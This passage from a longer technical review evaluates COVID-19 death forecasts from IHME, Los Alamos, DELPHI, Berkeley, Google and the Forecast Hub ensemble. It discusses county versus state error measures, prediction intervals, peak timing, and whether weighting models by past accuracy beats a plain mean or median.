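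| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 71% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 141% | 61% |

A state with 100 expected deaths might consist of 50 counties with two each. Chance alone makes the state's count vary by about 10% and each county's by about 70%. Real counts vary more because infections cluster in places such as nursing homes.

Percent error is a poor measure for counties with few deaths. If a county averages two deaths a week and the forecast is two, the error is 100% when one person dies and 50% when four do. In about one week in seven nobody dies, and the error is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero.

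Absolute error has the opposite fault, because it makes any forecaster look accurate in small counties. A perfect forecast misses by about eight deaths on average where 100 are expected, and by about one where two are expected. Absolute error can even favor a forecast of zero over the true average. In a county with 0.5 expected deaths, forecasting zero misses by 0.5 on average, while forecasting 0.5 misses by 0.6. When errors are averaged over all counties, a few large counties contribute most of the error, and thousands with few deaths pull the average down.

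### Why medians and ranges don't add up

A state's expected deaths are the sum of its counties' expected deaths, but the same isn't generally true of medians. A county with 0.5 expected deaths has no deaths 61% of the time, so its median forecast is zero. In a state made up of 100 such counties, the county medians add up to zero, even though the state's expected deaths are 50.

The limits of county prediction intervals can't simply be added to get a state interval. Consider a state with four counties, each with 25 expected deaths and a 95% interval of about 15 to 35. Adding the limits gives 60 to 140 for the state. If the counties' errors are independent, the right interval is about 80 to 120, because all four counties are unlikely to land near their upper limits in the same week. If a new variant or lifted restrictions push deaths up in all four together, the wider interval is closer to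 the truth.

To get a state range from county forecasts, a modeler needs to simulate the counties together, add them up within each run, and take the range of the totals. IHME used this method to get its national range from its state curves. The Forecast Hub's format doesn't allow it, because each team submits a separate set of quantiles for each place, with no information on whether a bad week in one place goes with a bad week in another. The Hub's ensemble had the same limit. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes it as the median of the models' forecasts at each quantile level, which works for one place but gives no way to add places together.

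### The three groups below the state level

Of the three groups, only IHME included areas smaller than a state in its first model. It began by modeling King and Snohomish counties, around Seattle, for the University of Washington's hospitals. When it extended the model to the whole country in March, it split Washington State into three populations: a nursing home in Kirkland with an intense early outbreak, the rest of King and Snohomish counties, and all the other counties.

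The split was sensible because deaths in one nursing home rise and fall much faster than in a city, and a single curve would have fitted neither well. IHME also had the ages of only 46 people who had died in the United States. It suspected that the nursing home outbreak had skewed this sample toward older people, so it averaged the US figures with those of Italy, China and South Korea.

DELPHI's developers attributed its high percent errors in areas with few deaths partly to the use of percent error, but they also wrote that DELPHI, like every SEIR-type model, is not designed for small populations with few interactions. Its equations move fractions of a population smoothly from one disease state to the next. If three people in a county are infectious and each infects an average of 0.3 others a day, the equations give 0.9 new infections. In a real county, there is about a 40% chance that nobody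 catches the virus that day, and one crowded funeral could infect 20 people.

Los Alamos's later model produced county death forecasts, but the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the main archive, accepted only case forecasts for counties. Its records therefore cannot be used to score the three groups on county deaths.

### Berkeley's county forecasts

In spring 2020, Altieri, Barter and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, forecast cumulative deaths up to two weeks ahead for each of more than 3,100 counties. They described the forecasts in *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts* (2020). They knew of no earlier county forecasts.

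The team began with five simple formulas. One gave each county its own exponential curve, fitted to its last five days of data. Two weeks ahead this had a typical error of 226%, because a few deaths in quick succession look like explosive growth. A straight line through the last four days had a typical error of 33%. Pooling the counties also helped. The best exponential formula was

$$\hat D_{t+1}=\exp\big(\beta_0+\beta_1\log(D_t+1)+\beta_2\log(C+1)+\beta_3\log(D'+1)+\beta_4\log(C'+1)\big),$$

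where *D* and *C* are the county's own cumulative deaths and cases, and *D′* and *C′* are the totals for its neighbors. Every county has the same five constants, so one that has just had its third death benefits from what happened in counties further along.

The final forecast is a weighted average of the straight line and the pooled formula. The weights depend on how well each has recently done in that county:

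$$w\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{j=0}^{6}0.5^{\,j}\,\big|\sqrt{\hat y_j}-\sqrt{y_j}\big|\Big).$$

Here ŷ is a forecast made three days ahead, *y* is the count, and *j* is the number of days ago, so yesterday's error matters twice as much as the error from the day before. If a county stays at 100 deaths for a week while one formula forecasts 110 each day and the other 121, the more accurate formula gets 62% of the weight. Adding data on social distancing or the day of the week did not improve the forecasts.

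The team tested its forecasts for 22 March to 20 June. For each day, it averaged the errors over all counties with at least ten deaths. The table gives the median and 90th percentile of those 91 daily averages.

| Days ahead | Percent error, middle day | Percent error, worst tenth of days | Error in deaths, middle day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2% | 22.6% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 12.2% | 32.0% | 8.6 |
| 7 | 15.1% | 42.5% | 10.6 |
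| 14 | 26.5% | 93.0% | 22.5 |

Berkeley's 15.1% error for counties is hard to compare with DELPHI's median error of 7.8% for US states, although both cover a similar forecast horizon. Berkeley averaged over counties, some with only ten deaths, where a miss of two deaths is a 20% error. DELPHI's figure is a median, so its worst states hardly affect it. The two tests also cover different weeks.

A data revision in a few counties could distort the average forecast error for counties nationwide. When New York added 3,778 probable deaths on 14 April, the Berkeley formulas treated the jump as growth and forecast far too many deaths there. On 28 April, the team's 14-day forecasts were off by an average of 91.9 deaths per county, compared with 29.5 after the team removed the jump by hand.

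### Ranges that cover quiet counties

The Berkeley team used a simple method to calculate prediction intervals for its county forecasts. It took a county's last five forecasts at the same horizon, found the largest percent error among them, and set the interval that percentage above and below the new forecast. The lower end could not fall below the current death count. If a county has 50 deaths, a forecast of 60, and a largest recent error of 20%, the calculation gives 48 to 72, so the team would publish 50 to 72.

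If the next error is no different in kind from the last five, it has a one in six chance of being the largest of the six, so the interval should contain the outcome five times in six, or 83% of the time.

The one-week intervals contained an average of 96% of outcomes across all counties between 11 May and 20 June. Across the 700 counties that had ten or more deaths by 11 June, the average was 88%, counted from 11 April or the day the county reached ten deaths, whichever was later. Both figures are above 83%, but the higher one is largely due to counties with almost no deaths. If a county has had no deaths, none are forecast and none occur, the interval contains the outcome every day without testing the method.

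Berkeley's 88% is a good result for spring 2020, when IHME's ranges for states often missed about half of daily counts. Berkeley had an easier task, though, because its ranges were for cumulative deaths, which change slowly. Its ranges were also wide. In the 700 counties, the width of the typical interval was 47% of the count at one week and 103% at two weeks. A county with 100 deaths would have had a two-week range of something like 100 to 200, which is of little help to a hospital.

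### Google's model on both scales

Researchers at Google built a model that forecast deaths by state and by county, and compared it with other groups' forecasts on each scale. It is the nearest thing to a link between Berkeley and the three groups. Arık, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, started from an SEIR model and added states for undetected infections, hospital patients, intensive care and ventilators. They let each transition rate vary with outside data such as mobility, population density and past cases:

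$$\text{rate}=\text{low}+(\text{high}-\text{low})\;\sigma\big(c+b_i+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}\big).$$

The function σ keeps the rate between fixed limits, **x** is the outside data, and all places share the weights **w** and the constant *c*. Only *b* is specific to each place *i*, and the fitting program penalizes large values of it, so a county with little data stays close to the common pattern. This is one way to address the DELPHI team's concern about small populations. The Google team dropped intensive care and ventilators from its county forecasts because nobody published those figures by county.

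The table gives errors for state forecasts of cumulative deaths, averaged over the first seven days. The root mean squared error squares each miss before averaging, so the largest misses count most. The paper labels the last model only "MIT", which is probably DELPHI.

| Forecast date | Measure, in deaths | Google | IHME | Los Alamos | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Mean absolute error | 43.7 | 103.3 | 70.0 | 111.8 |
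| 27 April | Root mean squared error | 88.6 | 292.9 | 146.5 | 472.6 |
| 4 May | Mean absolute error | 39.3 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 161.8 |
| 4 May | Root mean squared error | 79.5 | 158.9 | 171.6 | 587.6 |

On 4 May, the day IHME released its hybrid model, Los Alamos had a lower mean absolute error than IHME but a higher root mean squared error, so their ranking depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to a few large states. MIT's root mean squared error is several times its mean absolute error, which also suggests a few very large misses. An error of 4,000 deaths in one state would be enough to produce a root mean squared error of about 560.

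Part of Google's apparent large lead over the others probably comes from the data. Errors should grow with the horizon. For forecasts made on 1 June, Google's squared error rose from 28.5 over five days to 44.9 over 14. The Los Alamos error rose only from 148.2 to 152.9, so nearly all of it was already present at five days. This would happen if Los Alamos had trained on a different death count from the one Google used for scoring. A gap of 1,000 deaths in one state, such as a batch of probable deaths, would be enough to cause most of the Los Alamos error. The other groups' errors for that day's forecasts also changed little between the two horizons.

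In the supplement to the version they presented at a conference that December, Arık and colleagues compared Google's model with IHME's on six other dates from May to September. Twelve days ahead, Google's average error was 64 deaths per state and IHME's was 100. When they refitted Google's model to corrected counts from October for three forecast dates in June, its 14-day errors fell by between a tenth and a third, so errors in the original data had made its forecasts considerably less accurate.

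In county forecasts made on seven dates from June to August, Google's error over the next seven days averaged 1.1 deaths per county, and Berkeley's averaged 2.1.

### Why the two comparisons can't be joined

Google's error was about 35% lower than IHME's on states and 47% lower than Berkeley's on counties, but these margins don't establish that IHME is better than Berkeley. The comparisons cover different dates, and one scores the twelfth day while the other averages the first seven. Most importantly, the margins come from different tasks, and a 35% lead on states might not be 35% on counties, where chance makes up much more of every model's error.

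Comparing the raw county and state numbers is misleading. Nationwide, Berkeley's 2.1 deaths per county adds up to about 6,500 deaths across 3,100 counties, while IHME's 100 deaths per state adds up to 5,000 across 50 states.

Google's total error was about four times as large for counties as for states, using the same approach for the same week. For forecasts made on 8 June, its average error over seven days was 16.9 deaths per state, or about 850 summed across the country. Its average error per county was between 1.1 and 1.2 deaths, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, or about 3,600 summed across the country.

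The choice of counties also affects the measured error. Berkeley reported a seven-day error of 10.6 deaths per county for its own model, while Arık and colleagues at Google measured that model's error at between 1.5 and 1.7 in May and June. Berkeley included only counties with ten or more deaths and scored the seventh day, whereas Google included every county and averaged over all seven days. The *New York Times* data combined the five counties of New York City, so Berkeley used the USAFacts count, which kept them separate.

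Neither team compared its county forecasts with a simple rule, but forecasts made on 11 May can be roughly checked against a forecast of no further deaths anywhere. The national count rose by about 1,300 a day over the next two weeks, so over the first seven days that rule would miss by an average of four days' worth of deaths. That is 5,200 deaths, or about 1.7 per county. Google's paper gives 1.65 for Berkeley and 1.42 for Google. Over 14 days the rule would miss by about 3.1 deaths per county, against 3.13 for Berkeley and 2.41 for Google. On this measure the Berkeley forecasts were no better than assuming no further deaths. This result reflects the measure at least as much as the Berkeley forecasts, because averaging over thousands of counties with few or no new deaths favors forecasts of zero.

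### Scores that work at both scales

One remedy is to transform the counts before scoring the forecasts. Berkeley reported some errors on a square-root scale, and Bosse later proposed using logarithms. A county can report zero, which has no logarithm, so the evaluator first adds one to every count. The table shows scores for four forecasts.

| Forecast | Reported | Absolute error | Percent error | Square-root error | Log error |
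|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 5.86 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1.85 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The log scale gives the first two misses the same penalty, which makes sense for comparing states. It works poorly for counties because forecasting one death where none occurred is penalized as much as forecasting 400 where 200 occurred. Thousands of counties with few or no deaths would therefore determine the ranking.

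The square root falls in between. Chance moves the square root of a count by a similar amount in large and small places, about 0.5 when 100 deaths are expected and about 0.6 when two are. An error of 0.59 on the third forecast is therefore about what chance would produce, while 5.86 on the first is not. The square root is a reasonable choice for a mix of large and small places, though it still won't make a state-only group comparable with a county group.

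### Whether county detail is worth the noise

*Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, a study of 36 teams' county forecasts of cases, favors county forecasts over state forecasts because they are closer to local conditions and officials can act on them. This argument is strongest for decisions about hospitals and reopening, because patients go to a nearby hospital and a governor can reopen a state county by county.

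A nonprofit, Response4Life, used the Berkeley forecasts to decide which hospitals most urgently needed medical supplies. The Berkeley team divided each county's deaths among its hospitals in proportion to their staff. It then ranked all the hospitals in the country by deaths so far and again by deaths forecast for the next seven days, and averaged each hospital's two ranks. This method doesn't need very accurate forecasts. A county with 200 expected deaths will rank above one with five even if both forecasts are off by 40%, and half of the score depends only on deaths so far.

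County forecasts also show which communities have the largest errors, which state totals can't. Arık and colleagues found that their model's absolute errors were larger in counties with a higher share of Black and Hispanic residents, largely because more people had died there. Dividing the errors by the number of new deaths reduced this pattern but didn't remove it. They also found that Berkeley's forecasts were more often too low in counties where minorities made up more of the population. A charity that used those forecasts to distribute supplies would send too few to those counties.

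Most counties had too few deaths for a weekly forecast to be of much use. An official can recover some precision by combining counties that share hospitals. Ten counties with two expected deaths each have 20 between them, and chance variation falls from 71% to 22% of the expected count. Combining four weeks as well brings it down to 11%. Combining can also make a forecaster look more accurate when the forecasts are no better. Wen-Hao Chiang and colleagues, who also forecast county deaths in 2020, reported percent errors that fell as the horizon grew. This puzzled the Berkeley team until it learned that Chiang's group had added up new deaths over the whole period and over a group of counties before calculating the error.

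Chance affects county forecasts less if they predict cases instead of deaths. If one reported case in 50 ends in death, a county with two expected deaths has about 100 cases, and chance moves that number by only about 10%. This is a good reason for a forecast archive to collect cases by county and deaths by state. But reported cases depend on how much testing is done, which is why IHME based its forecasts on deaths.

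## Whether past accuracy predicted future accuracy

An official who needed a death forecast in 2020 could follow whichever of the three models had the best record, switch when another model's record became better, or combine several forecasts. The first two options work only if accurate models tend to stay accurate. Officials also had to wait to learn how accurate a forecast was. They could not score a six-week forecast issued on 20 April until 1 June, and by then IHME had replaced its model twice.

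In the comparison by IHME's staff, Los Alamos had the lowest six-week error for forecasts released in April, and IHME's hybrid had the lowest in May. Someone who stayed with Los Alamos because of its April score would have had a median error of 14.0% in May instead of 11.6%. That difference is small, but it is only a rough guide because it comes from one pair of months and the places covered were changing.

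### Rankings in the Forecast Hub

Cramer and colleagues used the Hub's data for a much larger test, ranking the models on each combination of place, week and horizon, up to 17,006 in all. They rescaled each rank from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, so third place among 21 models counts as 0.9. Every model came first on some of these forecasts, including models with poor averages.

A few models often ranked near the top or the bottom and seldom in the middle. Cramer and colleagues name JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT as examples and attribute this to overconfidence, because narrow ranges tend to score either very well or very badly. IHME's 95% ranges missed slightly more often than Bucky's, so its ranks may have varied in a similar way.

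Over the whole period, IHME came 12th of 28 on relative WIS, Los Alamos 14th, and DELPHI tied for 17th. Ten single models had better records than any of the three. Cramer and colleagues divided the 79 weeks into four phases, and different models led in different phases. Only four models, none of them from these three groups, beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three phases. A group could miss that list by forecasting badly or by skipping too many weeks of a phase.

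Accuracy also varied by location. Only the Hub's ensemble beat the baseline everywhere, so IHME, Los Alamos and DELPHI each had at least one place where repeating last week's deaths would have been at least as accurate. A state official therefore couldn't safely rely on a model's average accuracy nationwide, and the model's record in that state was short and noisy.

### Turning points

Most weeks in an epidemic resemble the week before, but forecasts are most valuable when the trend changes. Friedman and colleagues measured how well the seven international models predicted the date when daily deaths would peak. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made one week before the peak, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight. The models tended to predict the peak about a week too early.

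The one-week figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers forecasts made 7 to 13 days before the peak. Guessing that deaths were peaking on the day of the forecast would have missed by the same amount. At eight weeks, that guess would have missed by about 59 days, roughly twice the models' error. The models therefore added information about distant peaks, but an error of a month is too large for scheduling staff or beds.

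Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2023), in *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*, studied ten state peaks in the spring and summer of 2020. They needed archives of daily state forecasts, which only four of the 33 models on the CDC's list had, and DELPHI was not one of the four. For each model, they checked whether forecasts made in the 40 days before a peak put the peak in the future, and whether forecasts made in the two weeks after the peak put it in the past. They also measured the error in total deaths over the 28 days after each forecast.

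| Model | Correct before the peak | Correct after the peak | Average error, next 28 days' deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHME | 81% | 79% | 42% |
| Los Alamos | 38% | 100% | 38% |
| Gu | 66% | 90% | 33% |
| Texas | 52% | 91% | 65% |

A model that always forecast falling deaths would score 0% before the peak and 100% after it. Los Alamos tended to forecast falling deaths, so its perfect score after the peak is weak evidence that it could detect a peak. IHME was better at forecasting, before the peak, that deaths would keep rising. On total deaths the two differ by only four points, with a standard deviation across peaks of 11 or 12. The study scored Los Alamos on eight peaks and IHME on ten.

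Dautel and colleagues also examined whether models that forecast a peak accurately continued to do so. IHME often forecast a peak date close to the true one well in advance, then moved away from it in later releases. Users at the time had no way of knowing which release was accurate. None of the models forecast the height of the peak consistently. Errors in height were about 50% three to six weeks ahead and still 20% to 25% close to the peak.

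Cramer and colleagues found that, in the waves they examined, models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. This makes it risky to correct a model by its past errors. Suppose a model always repeats last week's figure. While deaths rise by 20% a week, it forecasts 120 when 144 people die, and a user learns to multiply its forecasts by 1.2. If deaths then fall by 20% to 115, the model forecasts 144, which is 25% too high, and the user's correction raises the forecast to 173, which is 50% too high.

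Akre, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization*, suggest using a model's past errors to interpret its new forecasts. They built a website for comparing forecasts and give the example of a policymaker in mid-December 2020 who wants to know how many Americans will be dying each day by March. The policymaker finds that IHME and SIKJalpha have the best long-range records in rich countries, but that SIKJalpha has underpredicted US deaths for four months, and concludes that deaths may not fall as far as SIKJalpha predicts. This is reasonable if SIKJalpha tends to underpredict deaths whether they are rising or falling. If it underpredicted them because they were rising that autumn, the bias could disappear or reverse once deaths began to fall.

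Choosing the model that correctly predicted the last turning point has a different flaw. A group that forecast a surge every week would be right at the start of every wave. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the turning points rewards such a group, because the score ignores its false alarms in other weeks.

### Combining the forecasts

If two models forecast 80 and 140 deaths and 100 people die, the models miss by 20 and 40, but their mean, 110, misses by only 10. If they had forecast 120 and 140, the mean would have missed by 30, the average of their two errors. The mean's error is never larger than the average error of its members, and it is smaller whenever the outcome falls between their forecasts. The same is true of the WIS when the ensemble averages the members' quantiles level by level. The mean may not beat the best member, but the user doesn't have to know which member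 that is.

The Hub's ensemble at first averaged its members' forecasts. In late July 2020 it switched to the median at each of the 23 quantile levels, because one absurd forecast can distort a mean.

| Five models' forecasts of weekly deaths | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 | 110 | 110 |
| 90, 100, 110, 120, 1,000 | 284 | 110 |
| 90, 100, 110, 1,000, 1,000 | 460 | 110 |

Raising the highest forecast, by any amount, does not change the median. With five members, the median stays within the range of the other forecasts even if two are extreme, and with 25 it does so even if 12 are. Before the switch, Hub staff compared forecasts with reported deaths by eye and left out those that looked wrong.

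The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, compared with 0.79 for IHME, the best of the three groups. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. It beat the baseline in every location, by a wide margin in New York, New Jersey and Indiana (relative WIS of about 0.4) and narrowly in Vermont (about 0.9). It was the only model to rank in the top half on more than three-quarters of its forecasts. But it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, as expected of a median, because one of the other forecasts will usually be closer to the outcome.

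The best single models, UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm, came close, with scores of 0.63 and 0.64. An official who had picked either at the start would have lost very little accuracy, but would have had to choose it from dozens of models before the scores existed.

Taking the median of several forecasts doesn't correct the error when most of them are wrong in the same direction. If every model forecasts too few deaths, about half of them will be above the median and therefore more accurate than it. Something like this seems to have happened as the winter surge began. The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for the week ending 5 December 2020, and 15 of the 26 other models did better. The ensemble's 95% intervals also contained less than 80% of outcomes during the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida.

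### Weighting by past accuracy

An ensemble could also give more weight to models with better records. A simple method makes each weight inversely proportional to the model's past score, *S*, with an exponent λ that controls how strongly the record counts:

$$w_i=\frac{(1/S_i)^{\lambda}}{\sum_j (1/S_j)^{\lambda}}.$$

Every model gets the same weight when λ is zero, and nearly all the weight goes to the model with the best record when λ is very large. With the three groups' relative WIS as their past scores, λ = 1 gives IHME 37% of the weight, Los Alamos 34% and DELPHI 29%, which is fairly close to a plain mean. With λ = 5, they get 50%, 34% and 16%.

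Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, tested such methods on 60 models from the Hub. They recalculated the weights each week from the scores to date, and evaluated weekly-death forecasts from August 2020 to January 2022. They also tested a rule they called "previous best", which uses the model with the best record so far in each location. The table shows how much better or worse than a plain mean each method did on the WIS.

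| Method | Weekly deaths, all 74 weeks | First half | Second half | Cumulative deaths, 78 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +6.6% | +8.3% | +2.2% | +43.2% |
| Inverse score, λ = 1 | +3.8% | +4.1% | +2.7% | +23.3% |
| Inverse score, λ fitted to past data | +3.0% | +5.7% | −2.9% | +23.5% |
| Previous best | −19.7% | −13.4% | −30.1% | +17.5% |

The last row is the most direct evidence on the official's question. On weekly deaths, following the model with the best record was about 20% worse than averaging all the models, and it did worse in the second half, when the records were longer. Following the best record beat the mean on cumulative deaths only because a few extreme forecasts made the mean inaccurate, and the median was far better than both.

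Luck probably explains part of the failure. If 20 models are equally good, one of them will lead after ten weeks, and its chance of leading over the next ten is one in 20. The rule accepted a model after only five past forecasts, which favors lucky newcomers. Changes between phases of the pandemic would also have hurt the rule, since the longer records of 2021 included the previous winter.

The fitted exponent had the same problem on a single series, total US deaths. It beat the plain mean by 20% in the first half of the period but was 13% worse in the second. A λ of 1, which relies less on past accuracy, beat the plain mean by 8% in the first half and 3% in the second.

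*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 2023), a separate study of cumulative deaths up to January 2021, found that "previous best", which uses the model with the best past record, was 33% worse than the plain mean of the forecasts. Weighting models by the inverse of their past scores was about 2% better than the mean, and the median was about 3% worse. Gaps in the records made weighting harder, because a model that joined after a difficult winter can have a better average score than one that forecast through it. Only one of the 49 teams supplied every forecast in the 30-week test, and it did very badly.

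The two studies differ on how far single models trailed a combination. In the study of cumulative deaths, the best team was 1.3% behind the plain mean. In the study of weekly deaths, the best of 27 regular models was 39% behind. That second figure is hard to reconcile with the Hub's own scores, where UMass-MechBayes nearly matched the ensemble. Taylor and Taylor gave small states as much influence as large ones, which may account for some of the difference. No regular model beat the plain mean on the full forecast distribution in either comparison. On the 2022 study's cumulative forecasts, where a few extreme forecasts had distorted the mean, four of 25 models beat the mean, but none beat the median.

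A stricter kind of weighting looks more promising for the forecast ranges. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) used a method developed for combining the judgments of human experts. The method checks how often outcomes fell between a model's quantiles, gives no weight to models whose ranges fail a statistical test, and weights the rest mainly by how well they pass. For state deaths four weeks ahead in 2021, the resulting ensemble's ranges were wider but more reliable than those of the CDC's ensemble. The study included IHME's and DELPHI's models, but it identifies models only by letter, so its results can't be matched to either group.

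The Hub's organizers also tried more complicated ensembles. These were modestly more accurate, but their performance varied more from week to week, so the Hub kept the median for more than a year. It adopted a weighted method in late September 2021, according to Taylor and Taylor.

### When the model or the public changes

A model's past accuracy may not predict its future accuracy, because the model can change while its name stays the same. A user who dropped IHME over its April curve-fit forecasts would have missed its hybrid model, which was the best model in May. DELPHI added a term for second waves in late June, and Los Alamos was on its seventh iteration by December.

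Some groups also stopped forecasting. Youyang Gu's model did best overall in the validation study by Dautel and colleagues, but Gu stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020, just before the winter wave. Los Alamos issued its last forecast on 27 September 2021. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that changes in official policy can also make a forecast wrong without any fault in the model.

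People may also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a group forecasts 200 deaths a week, the governor closes restaurants in response, and 120 people die. The forecast will be scored as having an error of 67%, although it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* argues, against critics of the early models, that behavior, predictions and the epidemic change together, so a dire prediction can bring the numbers down.

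The argument is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse almost any forecast that was too high. It also fits the three groups' records poorly. IHME's first forecast was too low, whereas alarm at a forecast should push deaths below the number predicted. (A reassuring forecast could have the opposite effect if people relaxed because of it.) Reactions to forecasts, like policy assumptions, also matter less over the one to four weeks that the Hub scored.

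### Whether epidemic forecasting failed

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, June 2020) argued that epidemic forecasting had a poor record even before COVID-19. For example, modelers had predicted 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, but 457 people died. In 2020, one model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The paper also argued that even next-day forecasts of deaths had failed, but it based this on studies of IHME's ranges that Cripps and Tanner had helped write, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

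Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) also pointed to disagreement among models. A web version of their paper compares eight forecasts on the Hub's site on 3 June for US deaths in a week about a month away. The lowest was 2,419 and the highest 11,190. The 95% ranges together ran from under 100 to over 16,000.

According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought forecasts were necessary but unreliable, whereas the essayist Nassim Taleb objected to basing decisions on any single number when an epidemic can be vastly worse than expected. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modelers use the whole distribution. The Hub's 23 quantiles address part of Taleb's objection, but they stop at 99% and don't show how bad the worst 1% of outcomes could be.

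The main reply to Ioannidis and colleagues is the ensemble's record, which barely existed when they wrote. The Hub first issued an ensemble for weekly deaths in the week ending 6 June 2020. Over the following months it had 39% less error than the baseline, and its four-week-ahead forecasts were on average more accurate than the baseline's in every week of the evaluation. They counted disagreement among models against forecasting, but it also allows the errors of the ensemble's members to cancel. The examples Ioannidis and colleagues gave were mostly forecasts that proved too high, but IHME first forecast 81,000 deaths by the end of July, a total the country passed before the middle of May.

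This reply applies mainly to forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead. In 2021, most of the individual models that Colonna and colleagues tested did worse than a naive baseline. Case forecasts were weaker. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that 95% intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes while cases were growing in three waves. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of case models did no better than assuming cases would stay the same, and that ensembles were no better than other approaches. Reported deaths follow cases by weeks, so death forecasters can use case counts that have already been reported.

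Ioannidis and colleagues wanted forecasting to continue, but with open data and code, full distributions, and continuous checks of each model against what happened, which is close to what the Hub did. Their criticism is best supported for long-range forecasts, such as IHME's first, which covered four months. In the Hub's archive, error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, error at that range was about three to four times higher than at one week, mostly because their ranges left too little room for deaths to rise.
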